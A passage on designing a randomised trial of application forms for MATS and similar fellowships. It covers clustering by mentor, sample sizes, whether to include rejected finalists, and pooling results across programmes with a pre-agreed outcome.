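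The trial needs even more people when applicants work together. MATS let research teams submit a single plan in 2024, and a plan with three authors counts as one observation. Fellows who share a mentor may also tell each other about the question, so organisers could assign everyone with the same mentor to the same version of the form. But these fellows tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With four fellows per mentor and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, each arm of the trial would need 30 per cent more people, or 208 instead of 160.

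The trial would be faster if it included applicants who don't get a place. The 600 or so finalists for MATS's summer 2026 cohort would have been enough for three groups of 200. But the fellowship would have to ask them all for a plan and a revision, which is a lot of unpaid work for people who will mostly be rejected. And because most of them would never carry out their project under the programme, the trial could measure only changes to their plans.

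Several smaller fellowships could instead use the same forms and instructions for judges, randomise applicants within each programme, and combine their results. They would need to agree on the main outcome before seeing any data, so that none could pick the measure that made its own scheme look best. They could also follow the funded projects for a year or two to see which failures happened and which projects stopped. With only a few dozen projects in each group, though, they would probably detect only large differences.
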